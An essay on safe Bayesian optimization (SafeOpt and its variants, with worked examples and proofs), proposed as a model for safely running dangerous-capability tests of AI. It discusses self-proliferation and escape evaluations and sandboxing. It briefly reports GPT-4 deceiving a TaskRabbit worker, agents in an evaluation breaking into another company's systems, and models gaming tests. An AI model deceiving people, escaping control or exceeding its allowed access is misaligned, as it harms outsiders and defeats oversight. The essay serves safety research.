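# Safe Bayesian optimization and safe-set expansion as models for testing dangerous AI capabilities

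## Why a test can be dangerous, and what safe exploration promises

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning for experiments in which a bad trial does real damage. The experimenter wants to learn about an unknown function, such as how a patient responds to different treatments or how a robot behaves under different settings, without trying a setting whose outcome is unacceptable. The best-known algorithms start from a few settings that experts already accept as safe. They work outwards from there, trying a new setting only once the data make it very likely to be safe.

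Testing advanced AI poses a similar difficulty. Developers and governments want to know how close a model is to being able to do something catastrophic, such as breaking into critical computer networks or copying itself onto unsupervised machines. Finding a limit generally requires testing near it, and some of these tests would do harm if the model turned out to be over the limit.

For both fields, a *query* is one evaluation of the unknown function f at a chosen point x, such as one treatment tried on a patient or one test run of an AI model under stated conditions. The value f(x) is the query's safety value, and the *safety threshold* h is the lowest value the experimenter will accept. A query is safe if f(x) ≥ h and a *violation* if f(x) < h. The *safety margin* of a safe query is f(x) − h.

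### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for such tests and distinguishes them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists capabilities worth testing, including finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns money, buys computing power and runs further AI systems. Developers can produce such abilities unintentionally, since nobody specifies in advance everything a general-purpose model will learn.

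Companies increasingly bring in outsiders to run these evaluations before release, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get limited access and little time. Current tests are also better at finding a harmful capability than at ruling one out, which they cannot yet do, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

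One reason is that a model's measured ability depends heavily on how hard the testers try. *Elicitation* means bringing out the most a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: better prompts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticise each other. The gains can match those from training with five to twenty times more computing power. In mid-2026 AISI showed that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes its measured capability. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also calls for testing a version of the model that almost never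 refuses on safety grounds.

Elicitation therefore makes a test both more informative and more dangerous. A half-hearted test of a model that refuses is safe but reveals little. In a thorough test, the testers remove the refusals, add tools and computing power, and bring the model as close to the dangerous act as they can.

The standard precaution is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where testers can watch the model's actions and keep them away from real systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model runs outside the sandbox and the testing software passes the model's commands into it. AISI grades isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host computer is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but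 it was also running more and more evaluations that test whether an agent can escape.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) formally defines a sandbox with eight components, including the system under test, the boundary, the monitors and the means of intervention. The last component, R, is the residual risk, which covers whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. Such a sandbox reduces the harm from a violation, but choosing which test to run next is a separate problem, which safe exploration addresses.

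### The hazards of running the tests

Shevlane and colleagues gave an early and fairly complete statement of how evaluations can backfire. They list four hazards.

- **Spreading dangerous capabilities.** Published results can show that a new kind of attack is possible. Other people can train their own models on the test datasets or copy the elicitation techniques. Researchers may also build a dangerous model on purpose in order to study it, which the paper compares, where the work amounts to new research, with "gain-of-function" experiments in virology.
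- **Competitive pressure.** A developer that sees a rival's results may learn that it is behind, and cut corners on safety to catch up.
- **Superficial safety.** If developers train models to pass the tests, deliberately or because test questions leak into the training data, passing stops being evidence of anything.
- **Harm during the evaluation itself.**

The first three arise mostly from what people do with the tests and their results. The fourth comes from the run. Many evaluations expose the model to the outside world, and the paper's example is a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, which had the model write deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The harm there was at worst modest. But the paper adds that in the extreme case a badly managed test for self-proliferation "could end in actual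 proliferation". (In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation did break into another company's systems.)

Self-proliferation is awkward to test. If testers give a model a real chance to copy itself onto outside machines and it fails, they learn that it could not do so under those conditions. If it succeeds, they learn that it can, but a copy of the model is now running outside their control. Shevlane and colleagues sensibly ask that evaluations be "safe to implement" and that testers adopt safety protocols where necessary, but this leaves open how testers would know beforehand that a particular run is safe.

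One approach is to test the parts of a dangerous act instead of the whole. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, breaks autonomous replication into component abilities, such as extracting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a controlled environment, deploying onto new systems, and obtaining money or computing power. The testers then have to infer from the results how well the model would do at the whole task. Any cautious tester makes this kind of inference, from queries that were safe to run to one that might not be, and the mathematics for doing so is well developed.

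### Bayesian optimization and the Gaussian process

That mathematics comes from Bayesian optimization, a way of finding the best input to a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives the typical conditions. An evaluation takes minutes or hours, so the experimenter can run a few hundred at most. The inputs have no more than about twenty dimensions. The function is a "black box", meaning that the experimenter can put in x and observe f(x), often with some noise, but has no formula to work with. A statistical model uses the results so far to give a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried point, and an *acquisition function* uses these to score candidates for the next evaluation. The experimenter evaluates the candidate with the best score, updates the model and repeats.

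The statistical model is usually a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Before any data come in, the experimenter chooses a mean function (often zero everywhere) and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Kernels normally give nearby points a high correlation and distant points a low one. Given n measurements y, the prediction at a new point x is a normal distribution with

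posterior mean: μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance: σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(x) holds those between x and each measured point, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise. The posterior mean μ(x) is the best guess at f(x). The posterior variance σ²(x) is the remaining uncertainty, which equals the original variance minus what the measurements have removed. A 95% interval for f(x) runs from μ(x) − 1.96σ(x) to μ(x) + 1.96σ(x).

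Picture a horizontal line of possible queries with a band drawn above it, the band being the interval. At a point measured without noise the band pinches to zero width, and it widens again on either side. Take the smallest possible case, with one noise-free measurement of 2, a safety threshold of 0, a prior mean of 0 and the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points. The formulas then give:

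| Distance from the measured point | Best guess | 95% interval | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 to 2.00 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.33 to 2.79 | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.74 | −1.09 to 2.56 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.92 to 2.00 | 49% |

A single good result makes a nearby query look safe but gives almost no information about a query two units away. However, the last column depends on the kernel as much as on the data. If the experimenter had chosen a kernel under which the function varies twice as fast, the same measurement would give the 21% at a distance of 0.5. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) states the corresponding condition for the whole method, which succeeds if the true function belongs to the family of functions that the model assumes.

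### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Experimenters use this machinery for quite different purposes, and only one of them is safe exploration.

Constrained optimization aims to end up with a good answer that satisfies a constraint. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, imagine a company designing a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters must like. Their acquisition function multiplies the improvement expected from a recipe by the probability that the recipe meets the constraint. An even chance of failing therefore only halves a recipe's score, and the company may well bake it anyway. That is reasonable for cookies, since a bad batch wastes only one taste test. The same paper treats explosive mixtures of chemicals differently, because nobody wants to learn which mixtures explode by "trial and error explosions of our laboratory".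 For that case, it assumes the chemist already knows which mixtures are forbidden. An AI tester who already knew which test runs were dangerous would have much less need to run the test.

Boundary-finding instead aims to sort all the points into those above a threshold and those below it. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Nichol and colleagues, 2005) studies how to choose queries for this purpose, and *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos and colleagues, 2013) develops an algorithm with guarantees on how many measurements it needs. One application is mapping where a lake has too much algae. The algorithm next measures the point whose side of the threshold is most ambiguous. In the table above, that rule would choose the point at distance 2 over the one at distance 0.5, because the chance of a violation there is close to even. The lake researchers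 can safely sample both sides of the threshold, because a sensor that dips into a patch of algae does no harm.

Safe exploration requires every query to be safe, meaning that its value f(x) must be at least a threshold h. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of patients with spinal cord injuries who receive electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes. Some stimulation patterns help and others might hurt, and a physician cannot apply a painful one merely because it would be informative. Sui and colleagues point out that boundary-finding methods violate the safety requirement because they sample on both sides of the threshold. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, queries only points that it has already certified as safe.

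SafeOpt needs a *seed set* of queries already known to be safe and a known limit on how quickly the function can change. It may never find the best answer overall, because that answer may lie beyond an unsafe region that the algorithm will not cross. Its safety guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no query is unsafe, where δ is a small number that the experimenter picks.

Whether strict safety is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm a violation does. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish feasibility constraints, which an experimenter can break without serious consequences, from safety constraints, where a violation wrecks equipment or kills someone. They also allow for a budget of failures, which in the strictest problems is zero. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, made the budget adjustable.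 Their method limits the total amount of violation, counting large violations more heavily than small ones. An infinite budget gives ordinary constrained optimization, and a budget of zero gives something close to safe exploration. They tested the method on cooling equipment, where a brief overshoot in temperature is tolerable, and argued that in such cases strict safety only slows the search or leaves it stuck at a mediocre answer.

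AI evaluations span this whole range. If the worst outcome is an annoyed TaskRabbit worker, a small budget of violations seems fine, with an apology and some compensation. If the worst outcome is a model copying itself across the internet, the budget has to be zero or close to it. The hard cases are *near-threshold models*, which may be close to the capability at which testing them could itself cause severe harm. Like the lake researchers, testers of such a model want to know which side of a line it falls on, but they have to work under the physician's rule.

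SafeOpt shows that an experimenter can learn a good deal under that rule if six assumptions hold. The experimenter must have a safe place to start and a constraint that can be written down. Similar queries must have similar outcomes, and the experimenter must be able to see how close each query came to a violation. The system must not change its behaviour because it is being tested, and the remaining chance of failure must be acceptable. These assumptions are at least plausible for spinal stimulation. Could they also hold for tests of near-threshold AI?

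## How SafeOpt certifies and enlarges a safe set

SafeOpt turns the advice "try something close to what already worked" into an algorithm. In the version that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, the experimenter tries to maximize a function f(x) without ever letting it fall below a threshold h. In their work on spinal stimulation, for instance, the goal is a strong muscle response, and a response that is too weak counts as a violation.

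### From measurements to a safe set

The experimenter supplies five things:

- a finite list D of possible queries, with a distance d(x, x′) between any two of them
- the seed set S₀
- the safety threshold h
- a Gaussian process prior, meaning a kernel and a noise level
- a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of queries.

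After each measurement the algorithm updates the Gaussian process and computes an interval for f at every point:

μ(x) − √β·σ(x) to μ(x) + √β·σ(x)

The number β sets how cautious the interval is. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all the earlier intervals for the same point, so as data come in, the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises. Seed points start with a lower bound of h because the experimenter has vouched for their safety. All other points start with no bounds.

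The safe set grows by one rule. A new point x′ joins it if some point x already in the safe set satisfies

l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here l(x) is the worst plausible value at x, and L·d(x, x′) is the most that f could drop between x and x′. If the worst value minus the largest drop is at or above the threshold h, x′ must be safe. So x certifies every point within a distance of (l(x) − h)/L, and doubling the proven safety margin, l(x) − h, doubles that distance.

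If a seed lies exactly on the safety threshold, SafeOpt cannot certify any other point from it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) faced this problem in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, when they tuned the flight controller of a small four-rotor drone. Requiring every new setting to perform at least as well as the starting one would have kept the algorithm from leaving the start, so they accepted slightly worse performance as safe.

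### A worked example on a line

In this example, queries lie along a line, with h = 0, L = 2 and a single seed at x = 0, and we follow the expansion to the right.

| Point queried | Lower bound l(x) | Extra distance certified, l(x)/2 | Safe set now reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The steps shrink as the margin shrinks. At 0.9 the lower bound is 0, so no margin is left and expansion stops. If the true value there is also 0, further measurements will not enlarge the safe set.

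There may be a large safe region further on. For example, f might dip below zero between 0.9 and 1.2 and then climb to 3, higher than any value observed so far. SafeOpt will never reach this region, because it would have to query an uncertified point to do so. It would also miss the region beyond 0.9 if f only touched zero there and immediately rose again, even though the line would contain no violation. SafeOpt can't distinguish these cases using only points to the left of 0.9.

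A finite list of queries makes the stopping rule a little stricter. If the points are 0.1 apart, a point needs a proven margin of at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to certify its neighbour, so a stretch where the margin is positive but below 0.2 also blocks expansion. On a line, expansion can't get round such a stretch, but in two or more dimensions a chain of certified points may lead round an unsafe patch to the far side.

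### Choosing the next query

SafeOpt may query only points in the safe set. To decide which are worth querying, it picks out two groups of these points.

*Potential maximizers* are points that might be the best. A point qualifies if its upper bound u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. Otherwise the algorithm drops it, because another point is already known to be better.

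*Expanders* are points that might enlarge the safe set. A point x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified point x′. This is the safe-set rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one, so x qualifies if a very good measurement there would certify a new point. In the example, suppose the point 0.5 has just joined the safe set with an upper bound of 1.4. At best it could certify points up to 0.7 away, as far as 1.2, so it is an expander. Once repeated measurements have shown that its value is 0.6, it can certify points only as far as 0.8. When everything up to 0.8 is certified, it is no longer an expander and the algorithm stops querying it.

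SafeOpt then queries whichever point in the two groups has the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), so the user doesn't have to set a weight between exploring and optimizing. Early on, the most uncertain points tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, so most queries try to expand it. Later, the algorithm moves back and forth between the edge and promising points in the interior.

SafeOpt runs in stages. The safe set stays the same during each stage while the algorithm takes measurements, sometimes several at one point because they are noisy. Both groups shrink as the intervals narrow. When the evidence is strong enough to certify a new point, the next stage begins and the groups may grow again. The experimenter can stop when no interval in either group is wider than a chosen tolerance ε, and take the point with the highest lower bound as the answer.

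### The reachable set and the guarantee

Because the best point in D may lie beyond a gap, Sui and colleagues measure success against the best point that a cautious experimenter could ever reach. They define one step of expansion from a set S as

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

This step uses the true value f(x′), minus an allowance ε because noisy measurements cannot determine f exactly. Applying the step repeatedly, starting from the seed set, until it adds nothing more gives the *reachable set*. In the worked example, the reachable set ends at 0.9 when ε = 0. If ε = 0.1 and f falls linearly between the values in the table, it ends at 0.85, where f has fallen to 0.1.

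The theorem makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. Every query is safe: f(x_t) ≥ h for all t.
2. After at most t* queries, the algorithm's recommended point has a value within ε of the best value in the reachable set.

The first promise covers the whole run, however long it lasts. It does not allow a chance δ of failure at each query. The second depends on t*, the smallest whole number for which

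t* / (β γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

with β and γ taken at t*. N is the number of points in the reachable set calculated with ε = 0, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²), where s² is the noise variance. The quantity γ_t is the most information that any t measurements could give about f. It grows slowly for common kernels, since a measurement close to earlier ones adds little.

This bound is very loose. With 1,000 reachable points, a tolerance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the right-hand side is above a million before multiplying by β and γ. Halving the tolerance at least quadruples the bound. In practice SafeOpt produces useful results within tens or hundreds of queries, so the theorem is better treated as a proof that the algorithm cannot stall forever than as an estimate of how long it will take.

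The safety promise has a price too. For the proof, Sui and colleagues set

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

B is an upper limit on the complexity of f, measured by its squared *RKHS norm*. For a function built as a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is small if the function varies gently compared with the kernel, but large if it has sharp wiggles, because these require large weights that nearly cancel each other.

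With B = 1, δ = 0.05, ten queries and γ = 2, √β is about 300. The interval would then extend 300 standard deviations on either side of the best guess, and certifying anything new would take an enormous number of measurements. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses a later, much tighter multiplier, B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))). With the same figures and a noise level of s = 1, the interval extends between four and five standard deviations on either side.

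### Why the guarantee holds

The proof starts with an earlier theorem about Gaussian processes. When β is chosen as above, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside its interval at every point and every step. The rest of the proof assumes that the function stays inside these intervals.

Suppose SafeOpt used x to certify x′. Then f(x) ≥ l(x) because the interval is correct, and f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) because of the Lipschitz constant, so f(x′) ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Since SafeOpt queries only certified points, all its queries are safe.

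Proving that the safe set keeps growing until it contains every reachable point takes more work. While the safe set stays the same, SafeOpt queries the expander or potential maximizer with the widest interval. The total information available is limited, so after enough queries all these intervals are narrower than ε. Suppose some reachable point a is still uncertified at that stage and is one step away from a certified point z. By the definition of a step, f(z) − ε − L·d(z, a) ≥ h. The upper bound at z is at least f(z), so z is an expander. Its interval is therefore narrower than ε, and its lower bound l(z) is at least f(z) − ε. It follows that l(z) − L·d(z, a) ≥ h, so the safe-set rule certifies a, which contradicts the assumption that a is uncertified.

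Each expansion of the safe set adds at least one point, so the set can expand at most N times. One more stage is enough to determine the best point, which gives the N + 1 in the bound.

The proof uses all of the following assumptions.

- **A finite list of queries.** The experimenter can choose any certified point on it and carry out exactly that query.
- **A safe start.** The seed set is not empty, and every point in it really is safe.
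- **A known threshold on a measurable quantity.** After each query the experimenter sees f(x) plus some noise. Seeing only whether something went wrong would not be enough, because the rule needs to know how large the margin was.
- **A correct Lipschitz constant.** If L is too large, the algorithm is slow and may stop early. If it is too small, the algorithm can certify unsafe points, as the next section explains.
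- **A suitable kernel and a correct bound B** on the function's norm.
- **Well-behaved noise.** It averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size has a known limit.
- **A fixed function.** Querying x today does not change f(x) tomorrow, or the value at any other point.
- **Intervals as wide as the theory requires**, for a failure probability δ that the experimenter can accept.

The probability δ covers only the first step of the proof, where unlucky noise could leave the true function outside its confidence interval. It does not include the chance that the experimenter has got L, B or the seed set wrong. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that the guarantee needs no probabilistic assumption about the function, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the function within the norm bound. If the function does not fit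 the theorem's assumptions, however, the 1 − δ guarantee no longer applies.

### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other methods. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm with no safety rule, queries the point in D with the highest upper bound. Safe-UCB does the same but only within the safe set, which it certifies exactly as SafeOpt does. Comparing Safe-UCB with SafeOpt therefore shows what the expanders contribute.

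The first test used artificial functions that met the assumptions. The researchers drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a square divided into a 50 × 50 grid. For each function, they started runs from 100 random safe seeds, and each run lasted 100 queries. They estimated L from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same process. They scored a method by its *regret*, the gap between the best value in the reachable set and the best value it had found.

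SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it did not seek out low-valued points at the edge of the safe set, even when measuring them would have expanded the set to include better points. Both methods were very unlikely to query below the threshold. GP-UCB made a number of unsafe queries, but its regret was negative because it found points better than any in the reachable set. The safety constraint kept SafeOpt and Safe-UCB from reaching those points, even though every assumption held.

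The second test used MovieLens, a public collection of ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Each query recommended a film to a user, and its value was the user's rating from 1 to 5. The threshold was the average of all ratings. The researchers described each film by 20 numbers learned from other users' ratings, which let the algorithm estimate how similar films were. It could recommend only films that the user had rated, and it ran for 300 recommendations.

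One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB explored more widely, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than the other two methods. SafeOpt also made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

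The third test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations and the muscle activity each one produced in the lower limbs, across 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of the two electrodes in each configuration. GP-UCB again broke the safety limit quickly, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

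The film and rat tests replayed existing data. When the algorithm chose a configuration, the researchers gave it a previously recorded response, so its choices put no animal at risk. Replay is a sensible first test, and it lets researchers compare several methods under the same conditions. But it also makes the problem easier. In the rat test, the researchers fitted the kernel to the experimental recordings, so the algorithm started with an estimate of smoothness that someone testing a new treatment for the first time would not have.

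### Separating safety from performance

SafeOpt was first used on a real robot the same year, in the drone experiment mentioned above. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two numbers that determine how sharply the drone corrects its position. They started from a sluggish but stable setting and had 10,000 combinations to choose from, some of which would have caused a crash. The algorithm found a fast, smooth controller in 30 flights, none of which fell below the threshold. According to the researchers, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have first tried the setting with the most uncertain performance, which was unstable.

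Because a Lipschitz constant is hard to specify, they also dropped it and certified a point whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound there was above the threshold. In the small table in the previous section, with a threshold of 0, this rule would certify the point at distance 0.5, whose interval starts at 0.33, and reject the one at distance 1. The algorithm now relies on the kernel alone to infer the safety of one point from measurements at others, as do most later versions. The 2016 paper proves that the safety guarantee still holds if β is set according to the theory, although it is then difficult to prove that the algorithm will explore the whole reachable set.

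That paper mainly aimed to separate safety from performance. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, has one function to maximize and any number of safety functions, each with its own bounds. Every query measures all of these functions, and the algorithm certifies a point only if it passes on every safety function. An expander is now a point that might extend what is known about safety, whatever its performance.

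Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated drone controller, measuring performance by how closely the drone followed a sudden one-metre change of target position. At first they defined safety as adequate performance, as the 2015 algorithm does. Aggressive settings scored well because they moved the drone quickly, so the algorithm certified more and more of them as safe. But aggressive settings also amplify errors in the sensor readings, and the drone had a serious crash. The researchers aborted the run and added a second safety function, which required the drone to rotate at no more than 0.5 radians per second. With that limit, the algorithm explored other settings and stopped before breaking either constraint.

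Tracking error was a poor measure of danger for this controller, though it had worked for the simpler one, where the score also penalized violent movements. SafeOpt constrains only the quantity the experimenter specifies, and the experimenter can't tell from its data that a different quantity was needed.

The same paper extends the method to *contexts*, which are conditions that affect the outcome but that the optimizer does not choose, such as a drone's battery level. The kernel then describes how similar two contexts are, as well as two settings. The researchers treated flying speed as a context and started from what they had learned while the drone circled at 1 metre per second. They raised the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second, each time choosing the highest speed for which they already had a certified setting. This extension also assumes that the safe set is never empty for any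 context that arises. If it is empty, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

### Different ways of spending the queries

Other variants keep the safe set but change how the next certified point is chosen. StageOpt (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) first queries only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then runs an ordinary optimizer inside that set. This helps when safety and performance are measured on different scales, such as temperature and gripping force, because SafeOpt has to compare the widths of confidence intervals across the two scales. In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good points sooner.

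The same paper also tests a less specialized method, the one Gelbart and colleagues illustrated with cookies, under an equally strict safety requirement. The chance of any violation in a whole run had to stay below 10%, which over T queries allows a chance of only 0.1/T at each one. The method became so cautious that it failed to find the best point.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues also tested StageOpt on a person. Over ten weeks, a patient with paralysis in all four limbs took part in 564 trials of spinal stimulation, delivered through a 32-channel electrode and intended to improve grip. The algorithm applied no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen. Unlike the rat test, this experiment was live, and it is some of the best evidence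 that the approach works outside simulation, though it involved only one patient. The researchers also note that the method treats the patient's condition and responses as fixed over the ten weeks, which is a slightly awkward assumption for a treatment meant to produce recovery.

StageOpt maps the entire reachable safe region, even if the best point is nowhere near its edge. GoOSE, the algorithm of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids this by exploring only where the goal requires it. It works as an add-on to any ordinary optimizer:

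1. The optimizer proposes a query, which may be unsafe.
2. If the query is already certified, GoOSE lets it go ahead.
3. If not, GoOSE queries certified points that could help to certify the proposal.
4. Eventually it either certifies the proposal or establishes that it cannot do so to the required accuracy. In the second case it removes the proposal from the optimizer's options and asks for another.

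GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set uses lower bounds, like SafeOpt's safe set, and contains the points GoOSE may query. The optimistic set uses upper bounds and contains every point that GoOSE might eventually certify. The optimizer may propose any point in the optimistic set. In the worst case GoOSE needs about as many measurements as the earlier methods, but in simulations it reached good points faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. In a simulated Mars rover task, it found a first safe path with 30% of the measurements needed by SafeMDP, an adaptation of SafeOpt to moving agents covered in the section on sequences of actions.

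*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the most uncertain point is the right one to query, since measuring it may reveal little about the safety of other points. For each certified point x and every other point z, the method calculates how much a measurement at x is expected to reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It queries the x with the largest such reduction, unless another certified point would reveal more about the best safe value.

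The two rules perform differently when some measurements are noisier than others, because SafeOpt's choice ignores the noise and can waste queries where each measurement provides very little information. In tests with uneven noise in four and six dimensions, the information-based method found better points for the same number of queries. On 50 random two-dimensional functions with even noise, it did about as well as SafeOpt. Both methods broke the safety constraint very rarely, while an unrestricted optimizer broke it several hundred times as often.

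Bottero and colleagues also tested the methods on a function similar to the worked example above, in which the route to the best safe point ran through a long stretch where the safety margin was very thin. A method has to measure such a stretch very precisely to get through it. The information-based method did so without special tuning, while SafeOpt was slow unless its Lipschitz constant happened to suit the function.

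### How far practice follows the theory

Engineers have since used this family of algorithms fairly widely. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists applications to drones, rotating drives, legged robots and a type of inverted pendulum. It also lists the tuning of steering controllers for cars with LoSBO, a variant that relies only on a Lipschitz bound and that the next section explains. These problems mostly involve adjusting a handful of numbers. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) says that safe Bayesian optimization has succeeded in the real world but is limited to a few parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave two reasons for this limit in 2016. In many dimensions, choosing the next query takes a lot of computation, and a suitable Gaussian process is hard to specify.

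The practical versions also depart from the theorem in how they set the width of the interval. Calculating β requires the norm bound B, which is difficult to estimate, so experimenters usually fix the width by hand. The drone flights used two standard deviations and the GoOSE experiments used three. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a constant width roughly corresponds to limiting the chance of failure at each query rather than over the whole run. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) finds the same shortcut in most of these algorithms and argues that it makes their guarantees weak in practice. The 30 drone flights without a violation are good evidence that cautious expansion works on that drone, but the 1 − δ guarantee does not apply to them.

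## What happens when the smoothness bound is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on two numbers the experimenter must choose before the first query. The bound B on the RKHS norm determines the width of the confidence intervals, and the Lipschitz constant L determines how far from a point with a good result SafeOpt can certify other points as safe. If either number is too small, SafeOpt can certify an unsafe query.

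### Why safe data cannot supply the bounds

The Lipschitz constant is the easier of the two to picture because it is a limit on slope, in ordinary units such as degrees per second.

The RKHS norm is more abstract. Every kernel comes with a family of basic waves φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and each wave has a positive number λⱼ, which is typically smaller for faster waves. For a function f that is the weighted sum Σ wⱼ φⱼ(x), *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the formula

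squared RKHS norm of f = Σ wⱼ² / λⱼ

If a slow wave has λ = 0.5 and a fast one has λ = 0.001, a weight of 0.1 on the slow wave adds 0.02 to the squared norm, and the same weight on the fast wave adds 10.

Unlike a slope, the norm is defined only once the experimenter has chosen a kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of the sine wave sin(2πx) under three common kernels: 4.5 under the roughest, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. Even someone who knew this function exactly would have to recalculate the norm for each kernel.

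A norm bound also implies a limit on slope, because for any two points

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

For the kernel exp(−d²), the slope is at most about 1.41 × B. Some recent algorithms, including the one in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this inequality instead of a separate Lipschitz constant. In those algorithms, a B that is too small makes the intervals too narrow and the steps between points too long.

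Measuring the function at finitely many points gives only a lower limit on either number. The steepest slope between two measurements shows that L is at least that large, but the function may be steeper somewhere else. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) offers a lower confidence bound on L because nobody can estimate an upper one without sampling every possible input. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) notes that a standard estimation rule approaches the true constant as data accumulate but never gives an upper bound on it from finitely many samples.

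The norm behaves the same way. The smallest norm of any function that passes through a set of noise-free measurements is a lower limit on the true norm. With the kernel exp(−d²), a single measurement of 2 shows that the norm is at least 2. If the experimenter then measured −1 at a distance of 0.2, the lower limit would rise to 10.7. The experimenter could not have predicted this from the first measurement. With a safety threshold of 0, the measurement that revealed the larger norm would itself be a safety violation.

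*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) rules out sampling widely until the estimate of the smoothness bound settles, as an experimenter could in other fields. In safe exploration, the queries used to estimate the bound must already be safe.

Safe samples may also be unrepresentative, since a function is often steepest where it becomes dangerous. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a constant a at every step. If a = 0.9999, the distance shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 100,000 steps. If a = 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Measurements taken well inside the stable region would give little sign of such an abrupt change.

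Some assumption therefore has to come from outside the data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can certify any course of action as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system.

### The line example with the wrong slope

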